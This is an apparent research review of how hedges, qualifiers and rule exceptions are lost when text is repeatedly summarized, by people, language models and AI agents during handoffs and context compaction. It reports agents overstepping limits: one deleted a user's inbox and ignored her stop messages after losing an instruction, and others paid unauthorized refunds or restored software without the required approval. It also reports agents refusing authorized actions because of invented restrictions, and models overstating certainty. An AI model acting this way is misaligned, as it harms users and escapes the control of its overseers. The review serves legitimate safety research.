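So the researchers built their own chains from 16 *New England Journal of Medicine* abstracts, each about 2,000 characters long. They paid online workers to shorten each abstract in five steps, to 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and 64 characters. Each worker in a chain saw only the previous summary. Other workers wrote control summaries of the same lengths directly from the original abstract. Since both groups had the same length limits, any difference between them comes from passing the text along. Each abstract had eight chains and eight sets of controls.

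The summaries from the chains stated the abstract's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than controls of the same length did. Repetition therefore causes loss beyond what shortening causes. The loss was greater for the conclusion, which matters most to a reader, than for any other kind of information.

When a worker had written a good intermediate summary, later summaries were less distorted than the controls, apparently because that worker had already cut the text down to its essentials. So a chain of restatements isn't necessarily worse than one drastic cut if an early summary is good.

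The experiment gives less evidence about qualifiers. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues broke each abstract down into facts and graded whether a summary captured each one fully, captured only its essence, missed it or contradicted it. Several of these facts are scope limits, but there is no category for hedges. For a study of coffee and mortality, the scope limits include the participants' ages (50 to 71) and the exclusion of people with cancer, heart disease or stroke.

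The coffee study's conclusion was that coffee drinking "was inversely associated with" mortality "in non-smokers", which combines a cautious verb with a scope limit. A worker could drop the non-smokers, turn the association into a cause or garble the finding, and a low grade for the conclusion would not distinguish these errors. The loss of 25 points therefore cannot be converted into a rate at which people drop qualifiers. The full conclusion is 99 characters long, so even a worker with the original abstract had to cut something to reach 64.

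### Has anyone measured hedges in human chains?

The largest set of human experiments does not seem to have measured whether the loss of hedges, qualifiers and exceptions grows with each restatement. Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim ran ten experiments with about 11,000 participants for *The Dynamics of Distortion* (2021), in which people summarized news that others had already summarized. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *From Facts to Fake News*, retellers further from the source tended to select facts, offer their own interpretations and lean towards the negative. The American Marketing Association's *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (2022) likewise describes opinion replacing factual details.

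Neither account mentions hedges or certainty, and the results could support either answer to whether the loss grows with each restatement. Someone who replaces "the drug may cause headaches" with "this drug sounds awful" drops a hedge, but also replaces a claim about the drug with a personal reaction. A scope limit is a factual detail, so a decline in factual details may well include some scope limits, though how many is unknown.

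Ghafouri and Ferrara list among the known regularities of human communication that "expressed uncertainty diminishes through repetition". The two psychological studies they cite found that people rate a statement as truer after meeting it more than once in the same wording. That does not show that people drop hedges when they retell a statement.

Belem and colleagues note that earlier research measured changes in certainty between stages of science communication but did not isolate chains in which people repeat the same task. They propose an experiment in which people rewrite a claim one after another, some told to preserve its meaning and others told to preserve its certainty as well. Until someone runs it, nobody can say whether the loss in human rewrites levels off after the first step, as it did when models restated scientific findings, or keeps growing, as it did when they restated X-ray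 reports.

The closest human evidence is the path from paper to press release to news. In the 2011 university sample of Sumner and colleagues, 18% of the stories exaggerated a causal claim when the release had not, and 19% stayed within the paper's claims when the release had exaggerated. Treating these as the two rates in the simple model, the share of exaggerated versions would level off at

$$\frac{0.18}{0.18 + 0.19} \approx 0.49.$$

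Exaggeration appeared in 39% of the news stories. If another round of writers worked from those stories in the same way, the share would rise to about 43% by this calculation, and further rounds would bring it slowly closer to 49% but never past it.

The calculation assumes that later writers exaggerate as often as the journalists did. That may not hold, because press releases exaggerated 33% of the papers' claims, almost twice the rate at which journalists exaggerated the accurate releases. The 19% may also be too optimistic, because a journalist can open the original paper and correct the release, while the tenth person to retell a story may not know which paper it came from.

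## Why do qualifiers go before other content?

A qualifier might disappear because it is easy to cut, because people forget it, or because the writer has learned a style that leaves it out. Researchers have proposed these and several other explanations, and more than one may be true. Each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Length | Texts lose qualifiers when they get shorter and keep them when they don't |
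| Memory | People lose qualifiers when they work from memory and keep them when they can see the source |
| Conversation | People remember uncertain details but don't pass them on |
| Interpretation | Readers who take a claim broadly restate it broadly, even when they try to be accurate |
| Style | The same sentence loses more qualifiers when the writer aims for a genre that favours firm claims |
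| Training | A language model drops more qualifiers after it has been trained on people's preferences |
| Prior belief | Writers strengthen the claims they believe and weaken the ones they doubt |

### Shortening

Most qualifiers are grammatically optional. The invented sentence about the stroke drug has 28 words, but seven are enough for a complete claim: "The drug lowers the risk of stroke." A writer can delete the age limit, the condition or the exception and still have a complete sentence, but can't delete "the drug." A writer with room for only ten words therefore has little choice but to cut the qualifiers.

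If this is right, other optional details should disappear quickly too. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's long chains, quotes and percentages did disappear about as fast as hedges. But a shortage of space doesn't explain the loss of "may" well, because keeping it would add only one word to the seven-word claim.

Belem and colleagues used a regression to test whether length could account for the increases in certainty they found. It adjusted for the change in length, the similarity in meaning and the model that wrote the text. Shorter outputs were more likely to sound more certain than their source (a coefficient of −0.96), but rewriting a finding as news still made an increase more likely with these adjustments (0.74). If the regression is logistic, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, rewriting as news roughly doubled the odds of an increase ($e^{0.74} \approx 2.1$).

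The link with length may arise partly because dropping qualifiers shortens sentences. A model that drops "it is possible that" for a reason unrelated to brevity still produces a shorter sentence, so the regression cannot show that pressure to be brief made the model drop it.

Belem and colleagues also separately examined outputs within one word of the source's length. Several models still increased the certainty of about 45–55% of these when writing them as news. In an ordinary paraphrase of a sentence about the effects of a single meal, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves". The source had 12 words and the paraphrase 13, so the model strengthened the claim without saving any space.

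Space could still matter in some of these cases. A model that has to fit everything into one sentence may drop a hedge to make room for an opening such as "Researchers have discovered", which leaves the length unchanged. But the lack of space would not explain why the model chose that opening over the hedge.

### Remembering a detail and passing it on

In conversation, people usually restate things from memory. Liu and Fox Tree (2012), in *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling*, tested how listeners recalled precise quantities from spontaneous speech. Some quantities came with a hedge, some with "like" (as in "like twenty people") and some with neither. Listeners either retold the conversation to another person or answered questions about it.

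When listeners retold what they had heard, they were less likely to mention hedged quantities than unhedged ones. Yet they were more likely to remember hedged information, according to *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024). The suggested reason is that hedges make listeners engage more deeply with what they hear. This fits another experiment the paper describes, in which listeners responded to hedged descriptions with more clarifying questions and other signs of low confidence.

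So people may remember that something was uncertain and still not pass it on. They may think a doubtful number isn't worth repeating, or they may not want to be responsible for it.

However, these retellers left out the whole detail, not just its hedge. This can make an account sound firmer, as changing "may reduce" to "reduces" does, but it doesn't make any single claim more certain. Suppose a speaker gives ten details, four of them hedged, and the listener passes on 80% of the unhedged details and 40% of the hedged ones. On average, the retelling contains 4.8 unhedged details and 1.6 hedged ones, so the hedged share falls from 40% to 25%. A count of hedge words, like the one Jang and colleagues made in machine-learning abstracts, cannot show whether hedged claims were dropped or kept without their hedges.

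People also hedge less when they repeat themselves. Paige and colleagues marked the hedges in 63 accounts of a Roadrunner cartoon. Each speaker had watched the cartoon and told the story from memory three times, first to one listener and then, in varying order, to that listener again and to a new one. Speakers hedged most in the first telling and least when they repeated the story to the same listener, although they had seen nothing new in between.

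An earlier experiment shows why this can be reasonable. A speaker who had to identify pictures for a partner first described one as "a car, sort of silvery purple colored", and several rounds later as "the purple car". Once they had agreed on a description, the speaker no longer needed to present it as tentative. An outsider who heard only the last round would not know that the colour had been in doubt.

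These results may not apply to written claims. Paige and colleagues counted words such as "just" and "whatever" as hedges, though these often don't limit a claim. People also retell stories for many reasons, and Eslick (2011) notes in a dissertation on memory that they may sacrifice accuracy to make a story more entertaining or to support an argument.

People seem to lose words like "all" and "many" in memory itself. Leslie and Gelman (*Quantified statements are recalled as generics*, 2012) asked children and adults to remember generic facts, such as "Bees have five eyes", and quantified ones, such as "All bees have five eyes". Both age groups were more likely to misremember a quantified fact as a generic than the reverse, according to Sutherland, Cimpian and colleagues (2015). *Memory for generic and quantified sentences in Spanish-speaking children and adults* found the same pattern with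 sentences such as "Many owls eat at night".

Forgetting a single word could produce this pattern. Dropping "many" from "Many owls eat at night" leaves the generic "Owls eat at night", while the reverse change requires adding a word. Sutherland and colleagues write that follow-up studies ruled out alternative explanations. Psychologists who study generics often take the results as evidence that people generalize in generics by default.

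The drift towards generics doesn't always make a claim stronger. Remembering "many owls" as "owls" broadens the claim, but "bees have five eyes" is, if anything, weaker than "all bees have five eyes", because a generic allows for exceptions.

Forgetting is also a poor explanation for lost qualifiers when the writer can see the text. A language model paraphrasing a sentence has every word of it in its input, and a journalist with the press release open on the screen can reread it.

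### Reading a claim broadly

A writer can broaden a claim while faithfully restating what they understood it to mean. Suppose a scientist writes "statins reduce heart attacks" and means only the patients in the trial. A journalist who takes this to mean everyone might write that statins protect people from heart attacks, without knowing that the scientist meant something narrower.

The ratings that Peters and colleagues collected show that readers differ enough for this to happen. On a five-point scale for how widely a conclusion applies, participants rated past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than generics and hedged versions 0.30 points lower. The table shows how far each group's ratings of generics were from those of laypeople:

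| | How widely the claim applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, so an advanced degree alone does not seem to make people read generics more narrowly. The conclusions came from psychology and biomedicine, and researchers in those fields may know better how often such findings fail to hold elsewhere. But each group of other experts had only about 20 people.

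Psychologists and biomedical researchers also lowered their ratings more than laypeople did when a generic became a past-tense claim. The two language models lowered theirs less, and their gap with laypeople was 0.20 to 0.28 points wider for past-tense claims than for generics. If a model treats "lowered the risk" as nearly as broad as "lowers the risk", it may be less likely to preserve the tense, which could help explain why the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested so often moved findings into the present.

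Readers may also drop a hedge because they think it contains no information. Peters and colleagues asked people and language models for the best way to report a statistically significant result of medium size. Among the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% chose the past tense and 6% chose the bare generic. Many disliked "might", and one objected that a conclusion containing it "doesn't need any study at all to say that". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its runs, with the explanation that "might" can dilute the message. Like most of the human participants, DeepSeek usually chose "suggests" (56% of the time).

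Peters and colleagues suggest that language models may overuse generics in summaries because they overrate the credibility of generics. But nobody in the study restated anything. Psychologists rated generics cautiously, yet many psychology papers report findings in generics. Peters and colleagues suggest that this may be due to journals' space limits or an unconscious habit of generalizing. If experts write sentences they would distrust as readers, ratings are a weak guide to how anyone will summarize.

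Broad reading also cannot explain every loss. It best explains losses when the source already makes a generic statement or relies on the past tense to limit its claim. An explicit qualifier such as "in adults over 60" has no comparable ambiguity for a reader to misinterpret.

### Writing in a firm style

Science journalists favour confident verbs and short statements of what researchers found. Radiologists, by contrast, have established ways to express degrees of doubt, because doctors respond differently to "suspicious for" and "cannot exclude". Belem and colleagues suggest that language models learn these conventions from their training texts and apply them regardless of how certain the source was.

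Their comparison of tasks supports this for news. All five models changed the certainty of findings more often when rewriting them as news than when paraphrasing them. Both tasks used the same sentences, so the instruction must have caused the difference, although it changed the imagined audience as well as the style.

One finding was that the activity of certain channels in cells "is correlated with" how strongly their pores repel water. In Gemini's news version, this property "directly dictates" how the channels open and close. Most changes were smaller. When Belem and colleagues counted only pairs in which their judge found one text clearly more certain, the rate for news fell to between 4% and 16%. Four of the five models still increased certainty 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they decreased it.

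The evidence is weaker for radiology. Models changed the certainty of X-ray sentences less often, as the explanation predicts. But if they had learned to preserve a radiologist's doubt, they should also have preserved it through repeated paraphrasing, and instead certainty kept rising. Belem and colleagues offer another possible reason for the lower rates. A model may have seen firmer versions of a general scientific finding during training, but an observation about one patient's lungs has no familiar version to replace it. The choice of X-ray sentences may also matter, since half of them already sounded certain.

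Style also does not explain why models make claims more certain when they have been asked only to paraphrase.

### Rewarding confident answers

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word (or part of one) from a range of likely candidates, and at the usual settings the choice is partly random. Belem and colleagues found that when models always took the most probable word instead, certainty changed 9% to 20% more often, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes were increases. Random choice therefore doesn't seem to explain the lost hedges. The models apparently assign firmer wording a higher probability, which they must have learned to do.

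Language models may have learned to drop qualifiers because of people's ratings. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters find confident answers more helpful, the reward model will learn to give lower scores to answers that express doubt.

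Zhou and colleagues found signs of this in 2024 when they compared models at different stages of training on question answering. According to Belem and colleagues' account of the study, a preference for expressions that strengthen certainty appeared only after RLHF. The reward models and the human preference data penalized expressions of uncertainty.

But rewriting a text differs from answering a question because the source already expresses a degree of confidence, so the model doesn't have to set one itself. A rater might penalize "I think the capital is Canberra" and still want a summary to keep a scientist's "may". Zhou and colleagues did not study rewriting, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

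Later results also make it unlikely that training on preferences always has this effect. All the models that Belem and colleagues tested had been trained to follow instructions, yet GPT-5.4's news versions lost certainty more often than they gained it. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek preferred different wordings for the same result. If training is responsible, the effect must depend on details such as what the raters were told to reward.

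### Believing the claim

A writer who is convinced that a treatment works may drop the word "may" without noticing. A language model might do the same if the claim appeared often in its training data. Its summaries would then strengthen claims that fit that data and weaken claims that conflict with it.

Belem and colleagues tested this on the scientific findings. They asked the model for its view of each finding and turned the answer into a score for how strongly it supported or opposed the claim. They compared these scores with the direction and size of the changes in certainty. The correlation (Kendall's tau) was about −0.1, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Leaving ties aside, in a random pair of findings, the one the model supported more strongly would have the larger increase in certainty about 45% of the time, compared with 50%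 by chance.

So belief alone does not explain which claims became more certain. But a correlation test could miss an effect of belief if a model's beliefs hardly varied. A model that accepted nearly every published finding might strengthen them all. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave high credibility ratings, which makes this possible, although Belem and colleagues tested other models.

Belief may also matter more for extreme claims than for ordinary findings. For example, the model in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains toned down an extreme text on sweeteners and sugar.

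### Which explanations have direct support?

The best evidence for language models concerns style, because Belem and colleagues changed the instruction and kept the source the same. Length clearly goes along with certainty, but they did not ask models to write shorter or longer versions of the same finding. Experiments with people directly support both the reluctance to retell hedged details and the drift from "many owls" to "owls". How much either contributes when a journalist or press officer works from a written text is still conjecture.

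The effects of interpretation and training on restatements are also conjecture, but both could be tested. Researchers could ask people how widely a generic statement applies, then have them summarize it for someone else. If interpretation matters, those who gave the broadest ratings should write the broadest summaries. To test the effect of training, researchers could have a model summarize the same hedged sentences before and after it is trained on human preferences. If the earlier version drops just as many hedges, the preference for firm wording must come from its initial training text or from the task itself.

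## How does a constraint in an instruction differ from a hedge in a report?

When a report loses a qualifier, its readers may believe more than the evidence supports. When an instruction loses one, the recipient may do something the sender never allowed, or refuse to do something the sender wanted. Suppose the manager of an online shop gives an AI agent this instruction about refund requests, or tickets:

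> Refund up to $200 once the ticket is verified, except for flagged orders, and do not email the customer unless they ask for a receipt.

The instruction passes through two intermediaries before it reaches the agent that pays the refunds.

1. "Refund verified tickets up to $200. Some orders are flagged. Do not email customers." Flagged orders are still there, but nothing tells the next agent to leave them alone. The exception for receipts has gone.
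2. "Refund customers up to $200 and do not email them." Verification and flagged orders have gone too.

The last agent will pay refunds on unverified tickets and flagged orders. It will also refuse to send a receipt to a customer who asks for one.

### Which way each loss moves the limits

An instruction can be treated as a set of allowed actions. The philosopher David Lewis's *A problem about permission* describes a game in which one player gives orders to another. Each prohibition shrinks the set of actions the second player may take, and each permission enlarges it.

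Let $R$ be all refunds of up to $200, $V$ all refunds on verified tickets and $F$ all refunds on flagged orders. The manager allows the refunds that are in both $R$ and $V$ but not in $F$:

$$(R \cap V) \setminus F.$$

Dropping the verification condition leaves $R \setminus F$, and dropping the exception for flagged orders leaves $R \cap V$. Each set contains every refund the manager allowed, and usually some the manager did not allow.

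Losing the exception has the opposite effect for emails because it is an exception to a prohibition. The manager prohibits all emails except those that send a requested receipt. Without that exception, the agent might not send even requested receipts.

Suppose 100 customers each file a ticket asking for a refund of $200 or less. Seventy of the tickets are verified and 30 are not, and each group includes five tickets for flagged orders. Ten customers ask for a receipt.

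| What the last agent receives | Refunds allowed | Customers it may email |
|---|---|---|
| The full instruction | 65 | 10 |
| No "once the ticket is verified" | 90 | 10 |
| No "except for flagged orders" | 70 | 10 |
| No "unless they ask for a receipt" | 65 | 0 |
| No mention of email | 65 | 100 |
| The second intermediary's version | 100 | 0 |

The second intermediary's version permits 35 refunds that the manager ruled out and forbids 10 receipts that the manager wanted sent. It therefore gets 45 actions wrong, although the total number of allowed actions rises by only 25, from 75 to 100.

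Losing a hedge from a report can only increase a reader's confidence in the claim. In an instruction, "may" gives permission rather than expressing doubt. "You may refund the customer" lets the agent choose whether to give a refund. Without "may", it becomes an order, and the agent is no longer allowed to decline.

The first intermediary kept the rule about flagged orders but demoted it. Sun and colleagues divide an unmet requirement into four parts: that the agent must stop, what is missing, who can supply it and what the agent may do instead. A handoff can mention what is missing but omit the instruction to stop.

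### Too free and too restricted

The result in the row with no mention of email depends on the agent treating anything not forbidden as allowed. A more cautious agent might ask first. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) found signs of this caution in small language models working on invented office and coding tasks. Each agent summarized its own work, and a fresh copy continued from the summary without seeing the original request.

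Some summaries contained a restriction that the rules did not, such as a need for approval before publishing a document. Removing the false restriction did little to stop the second agent from asking for confirmation unless the summary also stated the true permission. The agent asked in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary, 119 when Chu replaced the restriction with neutral filler, and 43 when the summary stated the permission instead.

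In a later set of runs, 1.2% of one model's summaries contained an unsupported restriction and 0.1% contained an unsupported authorization. For another model, the figures were 2.4% and 1.3%. These are probably undercounts, because two AI readers checked only the summaries that a simple program had flagged. The sentences were also hard to judge. On a sample of 60, the kappa between Chu's labels and the AI readers' was only 0.38.

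*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) measured how both kinds of error affect an agent's actions. One model kept notes on an organization's changing permissions, and another acted on requests using only those notes. The requests came in pairs that differed in one detail that made only one of them authorized.

In one example, a buyer could spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a supplier, until an amendment limited the spending to lunches. A later purchasing record, which could not change permissions, listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model copied that category into its notes, and the second model ordered $6,000 of refreshments.

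For purchasing, when the note-taker updated free-text notes without rereading the history, the second model carried out 16.5% of the unauthorized requests and failed to carry out 16.8% of the authorized ones. When the note-taker wrote from the full history at once, the figures were 0.7% and 3.0%. In finance, the second model working from updated notes carried out 22.0% of unauthorized requests and failed to carry out 4.8% of authorized ones. The second models made neither kind of error when the notes were correct, so the errors came from faults in the notes. But some of those faults were added permissions, as with the refreshments, rather than lost qualifiers.

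### Rules and exceptions in law

Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* starts from an old legal maxim that people can infer a rule from the exceptions made to it. An agent told "no refunds on flagged orders" could guess that other orders qualify for refunds. But it can't infer the exception from the rule. Nothing in "Refund customers up to $200" suggests that an exception is missing, so the last agent has no particular reason to ask about one.

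Holton also discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's claim that nobody can list every exception to a legal rule. The manager's instruction is incomplete too, since it doesn't forbid refunding the same order twice, though a sensible agent would refuse to do so. In *Modeling Legal Rules* (2012), Holton describes how a court "distinguishes" a case when applying a rule routinely would cause an injustice. The court accepts that the case seems to fall under the rule and openly adds an exception.

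Agents can use judgment in a similar way, but it cannot replace a lost local rule. An agent could infer that it should not pay twice, but not that this shop had flagged a particular order. The agent may also lack the authority to make exceptions.

Loosening an exception can have the opposite effect to dropping it. If "unless they ask for a receipt" becomes "unless necessary", the agent may send more emails than the manager wanted. Even the original wording does not settle whether the agent may add an advertisement to the receipt. Philosophers have found it hard to say in general what else becomes permitted when someone permits one thing, a puzzle from Lewis that Yablo takes up in *A Problem about Permission and Possibility*.

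People also drop exceptions to rules when they summarize the law for the public. Blank and Osofsky (2017), in *Simplexity*, argue that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) explains tax law in clear, simple terms without drawing attention to its complexity. They describe a trade-off between accuracy and making the law understandable. Cauble (2019) mentions that the IRS might shorten its guidance by omitting details, caveats and exceptions. Taxpayers who don't know about an exception may pay too much if it limits a tax, or claim too much if it limits a deduction.

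US regulators have tried to stop summaries of employee benefit plans from omitting or playing down exceptions. A Department of Labor rule prohibits these summaries from minimizing exceptions and limitations, obscuring them or making them seem unimportant. The version on FindLaw also requires exceptions and limitations to be no less prominent than the benefits.

In a statement to a government advisory council on benefit plans, Wiedenbeck (2017) warned that shortened explanations often give the impression that no exceptions apply, but that too much detail hides a plan's main terms. These legal sources do not measure how often summaries lose exceptions, so they can't show whether exceptions disappear faster than hedges.

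### Why constraints may disappear like hedges

Like hedges, most constraints are grammatically optional. "Refund customers up to $200" is a complete instruction by itself.

Many constraints don't apply to the current step. An agent could process dozens of tickets before it reaches a flagged order. If it summarizes its work before then, the rule about flagged orders may look like background. For compaction, Chu prompted for a summary of what the user had requested, what the agent had done and found, and what remained to be done. The prompt did not separately mention rules, although a careful summarizer could include them in the request.

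*The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent had to recover an online service after a failed software update. If a staged test failed, the agent was to wait for the person in charge of the release instead of restoring an older version itself. When the summary left out the order to wait but kept the goal and mentioned that an older version was available, the agent restored that version. When the summary included the order, the same model asked the person in charge. A single pair of runs cannot show how often such an omission changes what an agent does.

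Something similar seems to have happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. In a post that Simon Willison quotes, she says she asked her agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked in a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent then lost the instruction. Fortune (2026) reports that it deleted her entire inbox, while Cerruti and colleagues give a figure of over two hundred messages. Yue's explanation does not come from a controlled test. If she is right, testing the agent on short tasks could not have revealed the problem.

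Summaries can also omit who said something. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) calls it "authority collapse" when an agent's memory loses the distinctions between sources that keep a suggestion from being mistaken for the user's decision. Of 42 summaries with false authorizations in Chu's later tests, 21 followed a comment from someone who had no power to approve the action, and 18 followed an approval that had since been withdrawn. Dropping "a colleague thinks" from "a colleague thinks this needs no approval" makes an opinion read as permission, much as dropping "was reported to be" makes a scientist's claim read as fact.

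An agent can break a rule that reached it intact if a fact the rule depends on has lost its hedge. Suppose a rule forbids refunds on flagged orders. One agent thinks an order is probably not flagged, but it has to answer yes or no, so it answers no. The next agent applies the rule to that answer and pays the refund, even though the order may be flagged. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes this problem in handoffs, where the first agent has to commit to one answer despite its doubts and the next agent treats that answer as settled.

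### Why they may last longer

A journalist has to reword a technical paper to turn it into a story, but an instruction can be passed on verbatim, for example by an orchestrator that pastes the manager's sentence into its message. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, recommends that every message to a subagent state which tools and actions are allowed and when to stop. Users can also create a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole earlier conversation.

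An agent may also be able to consult the original. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, one orchestrator asked a subagent to write software for reviewing contracts. Its message omitted the name of the field that held each file. The subagent's code looked for other names, so it never read the contract. An agent working alone in the same test reads the specification file itself, so it doesn't depend on such a message. But an agent that can check the original may not do so if the shortened instruction looks complete.

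Someone may notice when an agent breaks a rule, but some errors are easier to notice than others. A customer who can't get a receipt will probably complain, but one who receives an undeserved refund may not. Errors that let an agent do too much may therefore last longer. People may also notice too late. Yue sent her agent several messages telling it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer.

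Corrections can also create new errors. In Chu's held-out tests, 59 of 76 false restrictions came after the system had rejected a request. In one case, the system rejected an agent's request to publish release notes to the wrong place. The agent's summary then listed publishing as needing approval, even though publishing to the right place did not.

Finally, a model may have learned some rules in training, so it may refuse to help steal passwords even if its summary omits the rule against it. It could not have learned this shop's $200 limit that way.

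### What experiments should find

If these arguments are right, experiments on compaction and handoffs should show the following:

| Prediction | Reason | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An organization's own rules fade more than general safety norms | Models learn the general norms in training | Agents start breaking both equally often after a summary |
| Rules copied word for word do not fade | Nobody rewrites them | Agents break copied rules as often as summarized ones |
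| Tighter summaries lose more constraints | A summarizer can cut a constraint and keep the task | The loss is the same at every length |
| Rules for later steps fade more than rules for the current one | Later rules look like background | The timing of a rule makes no difference |
| Agents become too restricted as well as too free | Summaries can drop exceptions to prohibitions too | Unauthorized actions rise, but agents still carry out every authorized one |

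*Governance Decay* distinguishes an organization's own policies from norms that models learn in training. A test of whether a rule survives summarization has to examine the summary as well as the agent's behaviour, because an agent that refuses a dangerous request may be relying on its training even though the summary has lost the rule.

An agent can disobey even a rule that it can see, so copied rules provide a baseline for the other tests. If an agent breaks a copied rule in 10% of runs and a summarized one in 40%, only the extra 30 percentage points can be due to summarizing.

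A very short summary may omit the refund task, in which case the agent will pay no refunds and so break no refund rules. Researchers therefore also have to count how many of the authorized refunds the agent pays, to distinguish this from obedience.

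## Do an agent's rules survive when its history is summarized?

An agent's rules often don't survive summarization. In tests from 2026, a single round kept anywhere from about a sixth to four fifths of the instructions that agents had to follow, depending on which model wrote the summary, how long the summary could be and the type of instruction.

### How compaction works

At each step of a long task, the software around a language model, called a harness, sends the model the history so far: the user's messages, the model's replies and whatever its tools returned. The model can accept only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and this limit is its context window.

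The harness starts a compaction when the history comes close to the limit. *Lost in Context Compaction* writes the condition as

$$\ell(H) \geq \alpha L_{\max},$$

where $\ell(H)$ is the length of the history in tokens, $L_{\max}$ is the context window and $\alpha$ is a fraction that the developers choose. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* puts the usual fraction at 90–95%. With a window of one million tokens and $\alpha = 0.9$, compaction would start at 900,000 tokens. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that agents may also compact earlier, because models tend to do worse on long inputs even when the text fits.

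The harness then has a model, usually the one doing the task, summarize the work. The prompt calls mainly for what the model needs to continue, such as the goal, the state of the work and the next steps. Some prompts also call for rules, such as the "constraints, or preferences that should persist" in the prompt from *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.

Finally, the harness opens a new context with the system message (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue. Some harnesses also keep the last few turns or the files in use. If the summary omits something, the model loses access to it unless a copy exists elsewhere, such as in a file the agent can open. The next compaction summarizes a history that begins with this summary, so each new summary is partly a summary of the previous one.

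### Before and after one compaction

*Governance Decay* tests nine invented workplace situations. In one, a rule forbids emailing anyone outside the company. The agent does a long stretch of unrelated work, and then the user asks it to send a contract to an outside lawyer. The final request includes all the data the agent needs, so it can't refuse for lack of information. A program checks the action itself, such as the address on the email, so no judge has to interpret the agent's reply.

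Seven models went through each situation three times under each condition, which gives 27 sessions per model. The table shows how often they broke the rule.

| Model | Rule never stated | Rule in the full history | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
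| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

All seven models obeyed every rule that was in their context. Without any rule, they did the forbidden thing in only 47% of sessions, because they refused some of the requests anyway. One compaction raised the violation rate about two thirds of the way from zero to that level.

DeepSeek and Kimi broke rules more often after compaction than when nobody had stated the rule. *Governance Decay* suggests that a summary can drop the rule while making the pending task look normal. That may be right, but DeepSeek had 16 violations in 27 sessions after compaction and 10 in 27 when the rule was never stated, and chance could produce that difference.

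### The summary or the agent?

Compaction also changes the rest of the agent's history, so something other than the loss of the rule, such as a confused account of the task, could have caused the violations. To check, *Governance Decay* had three models from different companies judge whether each of 81 summaries kept the rule, and took the majority verdict. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 sessions where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where it didn't.

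One of the judges labelled every summary "dropped", so a rule counted as surviving only if both of the others found it. The 18 summaries that passed probably stated the rule clearly, and some of the 63 may have contained a weaker version. With only 18 sessions, the true violation rate when the rule survives could be as high as about 15%.

A more direct test compared summaries that differed only in whether they included the rule. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it could see the whole 5,900-token history. It broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary left it out, and in none when the same summary included it.

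The paper then tested three models working from each other's summaries, using the five organization-specific rules. Each cell in the table covers 15 sessions.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% | 60% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% | 53% |

GLM broke few rules when it worked from its own summaries, but more than half of them when it worked from DeepSeek's or Claude's. Its clean record in the main test therefore came from the summaries it wrote, not from acting more cautiously as an agent.

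*Governance Decay* concludes that violations depend on which model writes the summary, not on which model acts as the agent. This is a little too strong, since DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93% of sessions with DeepSeek as the agent and 33% with Claude. A more cautious agent does reduce violations, though much less than a better summary does.

A summarizer that does well in one harness may do badly in another. When LangMem, a library for agent memory, handled the compaction, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 14 of 20 sessions.

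### Which rules fade

Compaction increased violations of an organization's own rules much more than violations of general safety norms. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, for each of the nine situations.

| Local rules | Rise | General norms | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 | Don't delete production data | 14 |
| Don't email anyone outside the company | 62 | Don't read a private access key | 10 |
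| Send status reports through the set channel | 43 | Don't disclose a customer's social security number | 0 |
| Don't spend more than $100 | 43 | Don't turn off security logs | 0 |
| Make changes only in one server region | 33 | | |
| Average | 50 | Average | 6 |

This fits the prediction that agents keep to norms they learned in training, but it doesn't show that summaries preserve those norms any better.

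The increase in violations also depended on where the rule was. With three models and the five local rules, violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and 33 when a tool had returned it. They didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, which the harness left out of the compaction. Pinning works the same way, by keeping a rule word for word outside the summarized text. But the system message doesn't help much when people state their rules partway through a conversation.

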